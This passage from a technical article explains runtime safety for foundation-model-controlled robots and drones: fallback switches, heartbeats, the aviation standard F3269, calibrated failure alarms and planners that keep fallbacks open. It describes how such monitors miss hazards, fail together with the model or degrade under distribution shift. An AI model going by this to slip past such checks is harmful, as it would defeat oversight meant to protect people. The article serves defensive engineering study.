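| Wrong fallback (W) | The model sends the drone through the smoke to a parking lot | 3% |
| Wrongful return (B) | The smoke clears briefly, and the drone resumes its landing | 0.5% |

The *union bound* states that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their probabilities:

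P(M or L or W or B) ≤ P(M) + P(L) + P(W) + P(B) = 6.5%.

The bound holds even if the failures are not independent. The sum counts a flight with two failures twice, so overlap can only make the sum too high. With these numbers, the true probability is exactly 6.5 percent if the four failures never coincide, but it could be as low as 3 percent if the detector fails in the same scenes in which the model would choose the wrong fallback.

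This matters because the failures are unlikely to be independent. In Christensen and colleagues' tests, the models had the most trouble understanding scenes with small, inconspicuous hazards, such as a diver's warning flag or a distant person in the water, and their choices of path also varied most in these kinds of scenes. A model that mistakes the flag for an ordinary buoy may therefore steer too close to it.

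The bound is reliable only if all four of its rates describe the kinds of hazardous scene that the drone will meet. Tests without ice, for example, provide little evidence about icy pads. Engineers can measure the rate of wrong fallbacks using only scenes where the alarm went off in time, because multiplying that rate by the chance of a timely alarm could only lower it. They must also add a term for cases in which the model chooses the intended fallback but that fallback leads into a hazard of its own.

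Requiring a person to end every semantic fallback would remove from the sum the 0.5 percent for wrongful returns by the software. Making the detector more sensitive would reduce the 2 percent for missed alarms, but it would cause more false alarms, which this bound doesn't count.

If one flight in a thousand meets a hazard, the bound allows up to 6.5 failures per 100,000 flights. In commercial aviation, according to Hobbs and colleagues, "extremely improbable" means about one failure in a billion flight hours. If each flight lasted an hour, the bound in this example would be 65,000 times that rate. Improving the model would help, but demonstrating a rate near the aviation figure through tests alone would take an enormous number of flights.

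### When the trigger crashes, hangs or falls behind

A foundation model can also fail to answer, because its program crashes or freezes or because the drone loses its connection to the computer running the model. If the model can only request fallbacks, the physical guarantee still holds. But a switch that treats a missing answer as "no hazard" would let the drone continue with no semantic protection, perhaps without anyone noticing.

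A common safeguard is a *heartbeat*, a short message that a program sends on a fixed schedule to show that it is still running. The switch raises an alarm if the heartbeat stops. A heartbeat doesn't show that the model's answers are up to date, because the program that sends it may keep working while the model is stuck. Each answer should therefore carry the time the camera took the image. If the switch rejects answers based on images more than 4 seconds old, a drone flying at 2.5 meters per second will never act on an image taken more than 10 meters back.

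A *timeout* sets how long the switch will wait before it takes a default action. Christensen and colleagues' boat holds position by default if the model takes too long, the connection returns an error or no safe path is available. Holding position suits a slow boat in a sheltered harbor, but they point out that stopping can be impossible or increase the danger for some vessels. If an answer arrives after the timeout, the safest rule is to treat it as a new request and check it again, since the robot has already begun to do something else.

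If the system starts the fallback by default when the model doesn't respond, a network outage will cause a false alarm. A delivery company might accept this during a landing, where an undetected hazard could be serious, but let the drone continue if the connection drops for a few seconds in open air. In either case, the software that makes the decision has to keep running when the model's software stops.

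Nesti and colleagues isolate the switch from the neural network with a *hypervisor*, a small program that runs directly on the hardware and divides one computer into separate virtual machines. One virtual machine runs the neural network under Linux, which they treat as untrustworthy. The other runs the switch and the fallback controller and sends all commands to the motors. Each has its own processor cores and memory, so a crash on the Linux side should not stop the switch.

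The pendulum needs a new command every 4 milliseconds. Every 2 milliseconds, the switch checks whether the pendulum's state is still recoverable and whether the network has delivered a fresh output. Over 10,000 measurements, the time to send the state to the network, compute a command and return it ranged from 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds. The slowest case barely met the 4-millisecond deadline, so the check for fresh output is useful. When a strong push led the network toward instability, the switch activated the fallback, which steadied the pendulum before the network took over again.

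The pendulum's switch checks the current state instead of predicting the next one, so a single bad command could in principle carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the switch reacts. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this and report that it never happened in their experiments.

Their rover uses a laser scanner that measures distances ten times a second. As the rover approaches an obstacle, the switch limits its speed to 1.5 meters per second, then to 1, and finally stops it. When the team threw a cardboard box into its path, the stop began within one 100-millisecond period. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the network's speed commands. The network steered less steadily at up to 2 meters per second, but the switch slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

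The hypervisor added very little delay. More than 99 percent of test messages traveled between the virtual machines and back in 10 microseconds or less. The experiments are less informative about foundation models because the networks were tiny. The rover's network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and ran on ordinary processor cores. A foundation model would need a graphics processor or similar hardware, and Nesti and colleagues note that such hardware can make delays much more variable. They also describe no tests in which they deliberately crashed or froze the Linux side.

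Isolation addresses an old gap in the Simplex design. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) point out that the original design protects the machine only from faults in the complex controller. The guarantee no longer holds if an operating system failure stops the switch or the fallback controller.

One Simplex design uses a single processor and restarts it quickly. In every control cycle, the fallback controller runs first and places its command in the memory that feeds the motors. The complex controller runs next. The switch runs last and replaces the fallback command only if the complex controller's command is safe. If the complex controller or the switch fails, a safe command is already in place.

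A *watchdog timer*, a hardware countdown, handles the case where the fallback controller itself does not run. A monitoring program must regularly confirm that the fallback has finished on time. If it doesn't, the timer restarts the computer and reloads all the software from a read-only copy.

Even an instantaneous restart delays the programs, because the computer has to repeat any unfinished work. Abdi and colleagues give an example with three programs that need 1 unit of computing time in every 3, 2 in every 8 and 4 in every 22. All three normally meet their deadlines, but one restart at a bad moment makes one of them late. Engineers therefore have to reserve enough time to repeat work. The analysis also assumes that faults are rare and that they stop the critical programs from producing outputs, rather than changing those outputs. A foundation model could take much longer to reload than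 a small controller, but if it only requests fallbacks, the switch and the fallback controller can start working again before the model has reloaded.

### Should safety be inside the model or outside it?

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that robots need separate safety modules to check their foundation models. It distinguishes three kinds of safety: *action safety*, such as avoiding collisions; *decision safety*, or whether an action makes sense in context; and *human-centered safety*, or whether people find a robot predictable and trustworthy. A filter that enforces distances cannot detect that a soft toy doesn't belong on a hot stove, and a model that can detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision.

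One proposed design uses two gates. A decision gate examines plans and can reject them or ask the user for clarification. An action gate checks commands just before they reach the motors, and no command can bypass it. While a slow model is still evaluating a plan, the action gate can make the robot more cautious.

The gates also need to share information. Suppose a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks toward it. A decision gate with a simple rule against hot objects near children would stop the robot, leaving it holding the pan beside the child. Kim and colleagues propose that the decision gate instead send the action gate a larger minimum distance, such as 1 meter rather than the 0.3 meters used to avoid collisions. The action gate could then slow the robot and route it around the child, and the decision gate would reject the plan only if no such route existed.

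The main alternative is to train the model to be safe. Developers already use human feedback and written principles to make language models behave better, and an external check has less to catch if the robot rarely proposes a dangerous action. A trained model can also adapt its response to what the robot is doing, which matters because stopping is sometimes dangerous.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, studied models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot arm movements. They found that training a model not to start a task may not teach it to stop that task once it has begun. In one test, another model began turning on a stove, and models trained to avoid this task then took over. Some of them turned the stove on in nearly every run, although they had not done so when they controlled the robot from the beginning.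 In another test, some models left a bottle-placing task unfinished but dropped the bottle.

Liu and colleagues trained a model to hold the arm still and keep the gripper as it was at every stage of a prohibited task, while continuing to train it on the permitted tasks. After a takeover, it completed the prohibited tasks in 1.3 percent of runs, compared with 99.7 percent for the original model and 11.6 percent for the best of the other methods. It never dropped anything in these runs. On two sets of permitted tasks, it succeeded 96.9 and 93.1 percent of the time, slightly less often than the original.

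This is an impressive result, but 1.3 percent is a measured rate, not a guarantee. The training also covered specific prohibited tasks that the researchers had chosen in advance, and only those where a simple scripted command to hold still had already passed their safety checks. A separate switch could have issued the same command if it could detect when to do so. The experiments therefore didn't test training where no simple script is safe, which is where it would be most valuable.

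Kim and colleagues object that training alone leaves nothing to stop a mistaken model's commands from reaching the motors. They accept that training is useful but want an independent module to make the final decision. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) makes a similar argument about foundation-model systems in general. Many of these systems have several layers of safety checks, but they typically lack a certified operating region and a verified fallback with precise conditions for switching to it.

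The argument for separate modules is very strong for the physical claim, because verified logic can check any command from any model. It is weaker for the semantic claim, because the module that judges meaning will often be a foundation model too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies may share training data and so make the same mistakes.

If the robot's own model and a separate monitor each miss 5 percent of hazards, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same hazard 0.25 percent of the time. If they always fail on the same scenes, that figure is 5 percent and the monitor adds nothing. Unlike the union bound, multiplying the two error rates assumes independence, so engineers would have to measure how often the two fail together before claiming the 0.25 percent figure.

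### What the aviation standard asks for

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (F3269, 2021) already covers designs of this kind for aircraft. It applies to aircraft with functions that their makers have not developed to the usual aerospace standards, including functions based on machine learning. A safety monitor decides when to take control away from such a function, a switch carries out the decision, and one or more recovery functions serve as fallbacks. An input manager checks the data that these components use.

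All four kinds of component must be *assured*, meaning there is enough evidence that their developers were acceptably rigorous. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who were members of the group that revised the standard, explains these requirements. The level of rigor needed depends on what the complex function does. If an error in that function could be catastrophic, the monitor, the switch and the fallback must meet the same high level of assurance the function would have needed on its own.

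The fallback may perform less well than the complex function, but it must work safely in every condition where the complex function may operate. Each of those conditions also needs a monitor that can detect misbehavior and call a suitable fallback. If a condition lacks a safe fallback or a monitor, the developers must add what is missing or forbid the aircraft to operate in that condition. If several monitors recommend different actions, the safety monitor must send the switch one unambiguous choice. The safety monitor may later return control to the complex function, but the designers must prevent rapid switching back and forth.

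The standard's 2017 edition also advised manufacturers to minimize false alarms because they undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations. It added that repeated fallbacks on one mission may mean the complex function is not working properly. With a semantic trigger, they could equally mean the trigger is at fault.

A foundation model's judgment would count as unassured data, which the trusted components may not use until the input manager has validated it. The input manager could reject an old or badly formatted answer and perhaps check a report of fire against a thermal camera, but it could not confirm in general that the model had understood the scene. The standard therefore seems to allow a model to request fallbacks through the input manager, but not to replace the monitor or the switch. One of its worked examples has the same arrangement, with a machine-learning autopilot flying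 the aircraft, assured components limiting what it can do, and the pilot serving as a second fallback.

If only an unassured model can recognize a burning roof, the drone has no assured monitor for that hazard. Under the coverage rule that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, a developer who needed an assured monitor to show that the drone was safe would have to build one or keep the drone away from places where such fires could occur.

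## Can the chance of a missed alarm be bounded?

The chance of a missed alarm can be bounded if engineers have recorded enough examples of the danger and the dangers met in use resemble them. The 2 percent chance used in the earlier sum was invented, but *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) shows how to obtain such a number with a proof. Its design connects a learned alarm to a planner and bounds the chance that the robot ever breaks one of its limits. The danger there is a vision system that stops working properly, for instance in heavy rain, and only part of the result applies to a burning roof.

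### A planner that keeps a fallback ready

Suppose the delivery drone uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. In good weather the network is accurate to within a few centimeters, but in heavy rain its errors could be any size. Other sensors still measure the drone's tilt and speed. By the time the network fails, it is too late to plan a route to the field, because the drone no longer has a reliable estimate of its position.

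The planner in Fallback-Safe MPC therefore computes two plans at every control step. The nominal plan uses the network's estimates and pursues the task. The fallback plan uses only the sensors that will still work after a failure, and it must bring the robot within a fixed number of steps to a safe destination set where it can remain without the network. For example, a drone that has landed in a field no longer needs to know its exact position or look out for obstacles.

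Even a working network makes small errors, so engineers choose an error limit, such as 5 centimeters in each direction. Larger errors count as *perception faults*. The planner computes every position the drone could reach under the fallback plan, given any error within the limit and any wind up to a stated strength. All of those positions must satisfy the drone's constraints, and the final ones must lie in the safe destination set. Raising the error limit makes the planner more cautious in normal flight, while lowering it triggers the fallback more often.

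The nominal and fallback plans must start with the same command. After carrying it out, the drone is one step into both plans, so if the alarm sounds it can continue with the fallback. Without this rule, the first step of the nominal plan could take the drone to a position from which the fallback no longer works.

The shared command also gives the planner recursive feasibility until the alarm: if it has a valid pair of plans now, it will have one at the next step too. Suppose the current fallback plan has eleven commands. One step later, the drone has used the first, and the other ten still lead to the safe destination set. The planner can add a command that keeps the drone in the set, which makes eleven again. The positions reachable from the new estimate all lie within those that the planner has already checked, so the extended plan is valid. The planner may find a better one, but it always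 has at least this one. (Black-Box Simplex uses a similar argument for its stored sequence.)

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot then stays within its limits if no perception fault occurs before the step at which the alarm sounds. An alarm at the same step as the first fault is still in time, because the robot follows the fallback plan made one step earlier from a good estimate. The proof does not cover later alarms, such as those from a trigger that needs many steps to reach a judgment.

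### Setting the threshold from recorded faults

The alarm uses an *anomaly score*, a number that rises as the camera images look less familiar. Engineers have to decide how high the score must be before the alarm sounds. Sinha and colleagues adapt a method from Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, which works as follows:

1. Engineers run the robot many times in the conditions it will face. A supervisor that knows the robot's true state triggers the fallback at the first perception fault, so the robot stays safe while they collect data.
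2. From each run with a fault, they keep one number, the anomaly score at the moment the fault began.
3. In use, software compares each new score with the recorded ones. The alarm sounds unless nearly all of the recorded scores are higher.

Suppose engineers have recorded 20 faults and the alarm sounds whenever a score is above the lowest score among them. If a new fault arises in the same conditions as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking. The alarm misses the new fault only if its score ranks lowest, which has a probability of 1/21, or about 4.8 percent.

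The limit on missed faults comes from the recorded faults, so it holds even if the score is poor. If the score were a random number, the alarm would still miss at most 4.8 percent of faults, but it would also sound on about 95 percent of ordinary images. A better score reduces these false alarms.

Engineers keep only the first fault from each flight because separate flights are independent, while images from the same flight are not. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so the ranking argument would fail if engineers treated 20 flights with 100 faulty images each as 2,000 independent examples. The drone also checks its score hundreds of times per flight, and a small chance of error at each check could add up to a large one. To bound the chance of a miss, however, engineers need to consider only the check at the first fault. An alarm at that moment is early enough,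 and an earlier alarm also prevents a miss, so the chance of a miss over the whole flight is no greater than the chance that the threshold fails at that moment.

### The bound and the data it requires

The result for the whole system is

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV.

Here "safe" means the robot stays within its limits for the whole run, δ is the miss rate that engineers choose when they set the threshold, and |A| is the number of recorded faults. The term 1/(|A| + 1) allows for rounding, because ranking |A| + 1 scores can only divide probability into steps of that size.

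TV is the *total variation distance* between the faults in calibration and the faults in use, based on the robot's state, the network's estimate and the anomaly score at the moment a fault begins. It is the largest difference, from 0 to 1, between the probabilities of any event involving these quantities, such as a score below 3, under the two sets of conditions. Sinha and colleagues show that TV is 0 if the mix of environments stays the same and engineers collect the data with the same planner and a supervisor that knows the truth. With 99 recorded faults, δ = 4 percent and TV = 0, the robot is safe with a probability of at least 95 percent.

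To keep the total risk at a chosen level, engineers have to subtract 1/(|A| + 1) from that level before setting the threshold, where |A| is the number of recorded faults. The result is positive only if |A| + 1 is greater than 1 divided by the level. A 5 percent risk therefore requires more than 19 recorded faults, a 1 percent risk more than 99, and a 0.1 percent risk more than 999. With too few faults, the alarm always sounds.

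These are numbers of faults, not flights. Observing 20 faults takes about 60 test flights if a third of flights have a fault, and about 20,000 if one in a thousand does. Engineers can stage faults to save time, but the bound then depends on how closely the staged faults resemble real ones.

The formula is cautious in one respect, because its proof treats every flight as if it had a fault. If one flight in a thousand has a fault and the alarm misses at most 5 percent of faults, at most one flight in 20,000 has a missed fault.

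The guarantee is also weaker than it looks because the 5 percent is an average over all the sets of faults that engineers might have recorded, and the miss rate for a particular set can be higher. With 20 recorded faults and the threshold at the lowest score, the alarm will miss more than 10 percent of future faults if none of the recorded scores falls in the lowest tenth of the distribution of fault scores. The probability of this is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent.

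Luo and colleagues explain that this weaker promise is what makes such small samples sufficient. An alarm that misses 5 percent of dangers would still catch 30 out of 30 in a test about 21 percent of the time, so a perfect score on 30 cases does not prove with high confidence that the miss rate is below 5 percent. They consider the average guarantee adequate for a driver, who will rarely face more than one such danger. It is less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, because failures can be correlated. A delivery company would probably use the same threshold on all its drones, and one bank of fog could affect many of them at once. (In two sets of real driving data, Luo and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated.)

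### Tests on a drone and a taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues first tested the planner alone, using a simulated drone and a perfect alarm. The drone moved in a vertical plane and planned eleven steps ahead, each lasting 0.15 seconds. While vision worked, its position estimate was accurate to within 5 centimeters in each direction. When vision failed, the estimate became a random point up to 10 meters from the center of the area.

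In one scenario, the drone's vision failed 1.5 seconds into a landing attempt. Its safe destination set was the air at least 2 meters above the ground, where it could keep climbing gently without knowing its position. Fallback-Safe MPC aborted the landing and flew the drone up into that region. With a standard planner that allowed for small errors but not a complete failure, the drone crashed.

In the other scenario, the drone had to cross a strip of ground that represented a busy road, and it could land safely on either side. It kept a landing on the near side possible, slowed down, and crossed only when it had found a plan that reached the far side. A second comparison planner flew normally, looked for a fallback only after vision had failed, and came down on the road. These demonstrations don't measure reliability, but they show why engineers who add a fallback also have to make the planner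 account for it during nominal flight.

The test of the alarm used X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. An aircraft taxied along a runway at about 5 meters per second and had to stay within 6 meters of the center line. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and an error of more than 1.3 meters or 7 degrees counted as a fault. The network's 40,000 training images were all taken on clear mornings. In 20 runs where rain began after 20 seconds, the aircraft left the runway every time. The fallback was to brake to a stop.

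The team trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the clear-morning images. It reconstructs images unlike its training images poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as the anomaly score. In a third of the runs, on average, visibility worsened after 13 to 19 seconds because of darkness, rain, snow, blur or image noise.

The team used 100 runs for calibration and another 900 for testing. The measured miss rate stayed within the bound at every setting they tried. The false alarm rate, the rate of fallbacks in runs without a fault, was close to zero for total risks as low as 5 percent. At a total risk of 10 percent, no aircraft left the runway. Over 80 percent of the aircraft that the fallback stopped would otherwise have left it, and the fallback stopped the rest unnecessarily.

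That is a very good result for 100 calibration runs. Only about 33 of them would have had poor visibility, which is enough to bound the risk at 5 percent but far too few to bound it at 1 percent. But the 900 test runs came from the same mix of weather as the calibration runs, so TV was zero by design. The experiment confirms that the method works when its main assumption holds, but doesn't measure how quickly the method degrades in new weather.

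The design also cannot return to normal operation after a fault. For a semantic alarm, this matches the cautious policy of waiting for a person to end the fallback.

### Why normal data can't bound the misses

Recording faults is expensive, and many recent failure detectors for robots set their thresholds using only successful runs. *SAFE* (2025) monitors vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into robot movements. It uses numbers from inside the model to estimate whether the current task will fail, and sets the threshold so that at most a chosen share of successful runs cause an alarm. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) use the same kind of calibration.

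This procedure bounds the chance of a false alarm, but it can't bound the chance of a missed one, because successful runs contain no information about how high failures score. If an alarm gave each flight a random score, engineers could still set its threshold so that it flags 5 percent of ordinary flights, and that guarantee would be valid. But the alarm would also flag only 5 percent of the flights heading for a burning roof and miss the other 95 percent.

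*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a thesis on monitoring robots, tests a monitor that checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent and has a proven bound on false alarms. On a task where a robot had to cover an object, the monitor flagged 7 percent of successful runs. It caught only 12 percent of the failures in which the robot failed to make progress, since a robot can pursue the wrong plan consistently. Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older vision-language model, to watch the video raised detection to 88 percent, with false alarms in 11 percent of successful runs. There is no proven bound for the two monitors together. The thesis concludes that nobody can guarantee detection without either data on failures or assumptions about what unfamiliar cases are like.

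The same limit applies to a fast detector that compares each scene's embedding with those of ordinary landings. If engineers choose its threshold using only ordinary landings, they can estimate how often the drone will divert unnecessarily, but not how often it will miss a hazard such as a fire and land anyway.

### From perception faults to burning roofs

The planner needs little change to handle semantic hazards. When the roof is on fire, the drone can still determine its position, so the fallback plan can use all of the drone's sensors. The alarm is harder to adapt, and the first difficulty is the labels.

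In the taxiing test, software found the start of each fault by comparing the network's estimate with the simulator's true values. No instrument records when a roof becomes a bad place to land. A fire may smolder for ten minutes before any smoke is visible from above. If engineers date the hazard from ignition, the recorded scores will come from images of a normal-looking roof, and a threshold low enough to catch them will flag almost every roof. If they date it from when flames fill the picture, the threshold is easy to set, but an alarm that sounds only then still satisfies the bound, and the drone may already be too low to leave.

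The best label is probably the last control step at which the fallback would still avoid the fire, since that is the moment that matters for safety. This step depends on the drone's height and speed as well as on the fire, so engineers would have to compute it separately for each flight. *SAFE* avoids choosing a step by labeling whole runs as successes or failures. These labels take much less work to produce, but calibrating with them can't show that an alarm comes in time.

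Where good labels exist, calibration can limit misses for concepts that the state variables leave out. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept by example images. Its monitor classifies the concept as present when the embedding of the current image is close enough to the embedding of an example. To choose the distance threshold, the researchers label every moment of a set of recorded runs. As in Fallback-Safe MPC, each run contributes a single score, which here is the largest distance at which the concept truly applied. The researchers set the threshold so that it covers nearly all of these scores.

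The test used a simulated car that had to reach a corner of its map. With the calibrated threshold, the monitor detected 93 percent of the moments when the concept was present, compared with 83 percent for a threshold that balanced missed and false detections. The share of its detections that were correct fell from 87 to 79 percent, which is a reasonable trade-off for a safety alarm. But the labels came from a simulator that knew the car's position, and somebody had to supply images of the concept in advance.

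That requirement is the main obstacle for a semantic trigger. Suppose engineers calibrate an alarm on fires, ice and parked drones, and obtain a 95 percent bound. In use, a fifth of the hazards are of a new kind that scores lower than any of the recorded kinds, while the rest are as before. TV is then 0.2, and the bound falls to 75 percent. If all the hazards are of the new kind, TV is 1, and the lower bound on the probability of safety is −5 percent, which any drone meets.

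A new kind of hazard would not weaken the bound if the model scored it like the old ones. A foundation model may well give a flooded roof a high score even if the calibration set contained no floods. But engineers can't know whether it will do the same for hazards they have never recorded, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can put a tight bound on TV without further assumptions. To prove a bound on the model's misses, engineers therefore need a representative sample of hazards, even though the model was meant to spare them from having to list the hazards.

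The bound is still useful for familiar hazards. A delivery company that has filmed several hundred obstructed landing pads could calibrate for that hazard and claim a miss rate for it alone. The company would need tests to support its claims about everything else.

### When conditions change after calibration

A calibration can become outdated even without new hazards. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026), a paper on monitoring two-armed robots, warns that changes in the environment, worn hardware and drifting sensors can all invalidate a threshold.

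One response is to assume that the shift will stay below a stated size and widen the safety margin to cover it, as *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) does. (STL, or signal temporal logic, is a language for writing requirements about behavior over time.) The same idea works with the Fallback-Safe MPC bound. If engineers want a total risk of 5 percent and assume that TV is at most 2 percent, they have 3 percent left, which requires at least 33 recorded faults instead of 20. If TV might reach 5 percent, no amount of data is enough. The approach is sound, but engineers have to justify the assumed size of the shift, which is hardest for the rare hazards that matter most here.

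Engineers can also make the calibration data more varied. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) adds runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to the data that *SAFE* uses for training and calibration. On a real robot arm, the F1 score rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

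The method improves detection, but the first figure is still poor, because the arm failed so often in that test that an alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73. Rajaprakash and colleagues don't assume that the altered runs are statistically interchangeable with the originals, so the method has no proven error rate. They also set the threshold using successful runs, so the calibration wouldn't bound the chance of a missed alarm even in familiar conditions.

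A third possibility is to keep adjusting the alarm while the robot works. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, replayed 434 recorded runs of robot arms controlled by four vision-language-action models. They measured the probability that a failed run scores higher than a successful run of the same task, where 0.5 is chance. For a monitor that never changed, this probability was 0.62 on the task it had learned from and 0.536 after a switch to a new task or a new version of the model. Changing the threshold can't fix this, because if failed runs score no higher than successful ones, any threshold that catches most failures will also flag most successes.

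The monitor retrains the last layer of its network after every run, using only whether the run succeeded. This raised the post-switch figure to 0.656, clearly better than the unchanged monitor's but still far from reliable.

The monitor adjusts its threshold separately. After each successful run, the threshold rises by 0.045 if there was a false alarm and falls by 0.005 if there wasn't. These changes balance out when 10% of successful runs cause false alarms. After N successful runs, the overall false alarm rate is within 21/N of that 10% target, or about 2 percentage points after a thousand runs. The rule is a form of *adaptive conformal inference*. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) explains, this technique works without any assumption about how the data arise, but it requires the true outcome after each prediction.

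Jadhav and colleagues state that their bound doesn't cover detection. In principle, engineers could reverse the rule and adjust the threshold after each hazard, lowering it after every miss. With the same step size, the average miss rate would be guaranteed to be within 5 percentage points of the target only after 420 hazards. A robot arm that drops a cup can try again, but each missed fire could destroy the drone that lands in it. Simulated fires would avoid those losses, but the bound would then again depend on how closely they resemble real ones.

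## How can a robot keep its fallbacks open while a slow model is reasoning?

A robot can keep several fallbacks open by planning a path to each one and making all the paths begin with the same commands. It follows the shared part while the model reasons, then takes the branch the model chooses. Sinha and colleagues published a planner of this kind, AESOP, in 2024. It guarantees that the robot can carry out the chosen fallback as long as the model answers within a *latency bound*, K, the longest time the planner allows for reasoning.

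### What a slow answer costs

Suppose the braking robot from earlier is driving at 2 meters per second, can brake at 2 meters per second squared, and keeps its speed until a model tells it to stop. In 2024, when reasoning step by step in the cloud, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.1 seconds to answer on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds. With GPT-3.5 Turbo's average time, the robot would travel 6.2 meters while waiting and another meter while braking. With GPT-4's, it would need 38.8 meters in total.

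When the free distance d is fixed, the wait for the model limits the robot's speed. With a wait of τ seconds and a braking deceleration of b, a steady speed v is safe only if vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ d.

| Wait for the answer | Distance needed at 2 m/s | Highest steady speed with 5 m free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 m | 4.5 m/s |
| 3.1 s | 7.2 m | 1.4 m/s |
| 18.9 s | 38.8 m | 0.26 m/s |

The robot can wait longer for the model if it slows down as soon as an alarm sounds. At 2 meters per second with 5 meters free, it can wait 2 seconds before it has to brake. If it immediately slows to 1 meter per second, it can wait 4.5 seconds.

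The robot could also stop at once and wait for the model to finish, which is often the best policy for a slow ground robot. But some machines can't stop safely, such as a drone flying over a burning roof. Harmless objects also trigger many alarms, so a robot that stopped for every unfamiliar object would make slow progress.

Delay may do the most harm in unfamiliar scenes, which are the ones that set off an alarm. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, tested a vision-language-action model controlling a simulated robot arm. They counted a safety violation when the arm moved an uninvolved object more than 2 centimeters or pressed on something with more than 150 newtons. With the camera in its training position, a delay of 0.4 seconds raised the violation rate from 4.5 to 8 percent. With the camera rotated 60 degrees, the same delay raised the rate from 21.5 to 58.5 percent.

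The evidence comes from one model in simulation, but the effect was large and appeared in all ten tasks. The results suggest that engineers should also test a robot's delays in unfamiliar scenes. The arm in these tests was acting on old images. A planner that measures the robot's position at every step avoids part of this problem, although the slow model still assesses the scene from an old image.

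### Plans that begin alike

Suppose the delivery drone is descending toward the roof and has two safe destination sets, a field to the west and a parking lot to the east. At every control step, AESOP's planner solves one optimization problem to compute a *nominal plan*, which continues the landing, and a *recovery plan* for each destination set.

Let xᵢ(k) and uᵢ(k) be the state and the command in plan i, k steps from now, where plan 0 is the nominal plan. The planner minimizes the cost of the nominal plan, such as its distance from the landing pad, under five conditions:

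- Every plan starts from the drone's current state and follows the model of its motion, xᵢ(k + 1) = f(xᵢ(k), uᵢ(k)).
- Every state and command is within the drone's limits.
- Each recovery plan ends in its own safe destination set, so xᵢ(T + 1) is in Sᵢ. T is the planning horizon in steps.
- All the plans have the same first command, so uᵢ(0) = u₀(0).
- The recovery plans have the same commands for K steps, so uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for k = 0, …, K and every pair of recovery plans i and j.

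The shared first command comes from Fallback-Safe MPC. AESOP adds the last condition to preserve the choice between fallbacks until the model has answered.

The drone then flies as follows:

1. In normal flight, the planner chooses a set of fallbacks for which the problem has a solution, and the drone carries out the first command of the nominal plan. The fast detector examines each new observation.
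2. If the detector flags an observation, the software sends it to the slow reasoner with the list of fallbacks that are currently available.
3. While the reasoner works, the planner solves the problem again at every step for the same fallbacks. It reduces both K and T by the number of steps since the alarm.
4. If the reasoner picks a fallback, the planner drops the others, and the drone flies to the chosen destination.
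5. If the reasoner decides that the anomaly is harmless, normal flight resumes with the full K and T.

In the simulations, K was 15 steps and T was 40 steps, with each step lasting 0.1 seconds. Five steps after an alarm, the recovery plans therefore had to share the same commands for the next 10 steps and reach their destinations within the next 35.

The drone generally slows down after an alarm, though nobody programmed it to. The nominal plan still directs it toward the roof, while the recovery plans require it to stay within reach of both the field and the parking lot, and flying slowly usually satisfies both requirements.

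The algorithm checks the fast detector only in normal flight. If a second hazard appears while the slow model is reasoning about the first, it is not examined until the model answers. Once the drone has committed to a fallback, new hazards are not examined at all.

### The theorem and its proof

Sinha and colleagues assume that the optimization problem has a solution at the start for at least one fallback, and that the slow reasoner always answers within K steps. Their theorem then has three parts:

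1. The drone always stays within its state and command limits.
2. At every step, the problem has a solution for at least one fallback.
3. If the reasoner picks a fallback after an alarm, the drone is in that safe destination set T + 1 steps after the alarm, and stays there.

The theorem also assumes that the model of the drone's motion is exact and that the planner knows the drone's state. Unlike Fallback-Safe MPC, it does not allow for wind. Each safe destination set must be control invariant.

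The proof for normal flight uses the same induction as Fallback-Safe MPC. The rest of a valid recovery plan, plus one command that keeps the drone at its destination, is a valid recovery plan for the next step. The same commands can also serve as the nominal plan if necessary, since a nominal plan doesn't have to end anywhere in particular. The problem therefore has a solution at every step until an alarm.

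The proof doesn't need to add a command to the old plans during the wait. One step after the alarm, the planner requires one fewer shared command and allows one fewer step to reach each destination. What remains of the old plans meets these requirements exactly, so every fallback available at the alarm is still available when the answer arrives.

If the model selects a fallback, the drone already has a valid plan to reach it. The planner keeps shortening the horizon, so the drone can't postpone its arrival. It arrives by the deadline in part 3 of the theorem, and control invariance keeps it there.

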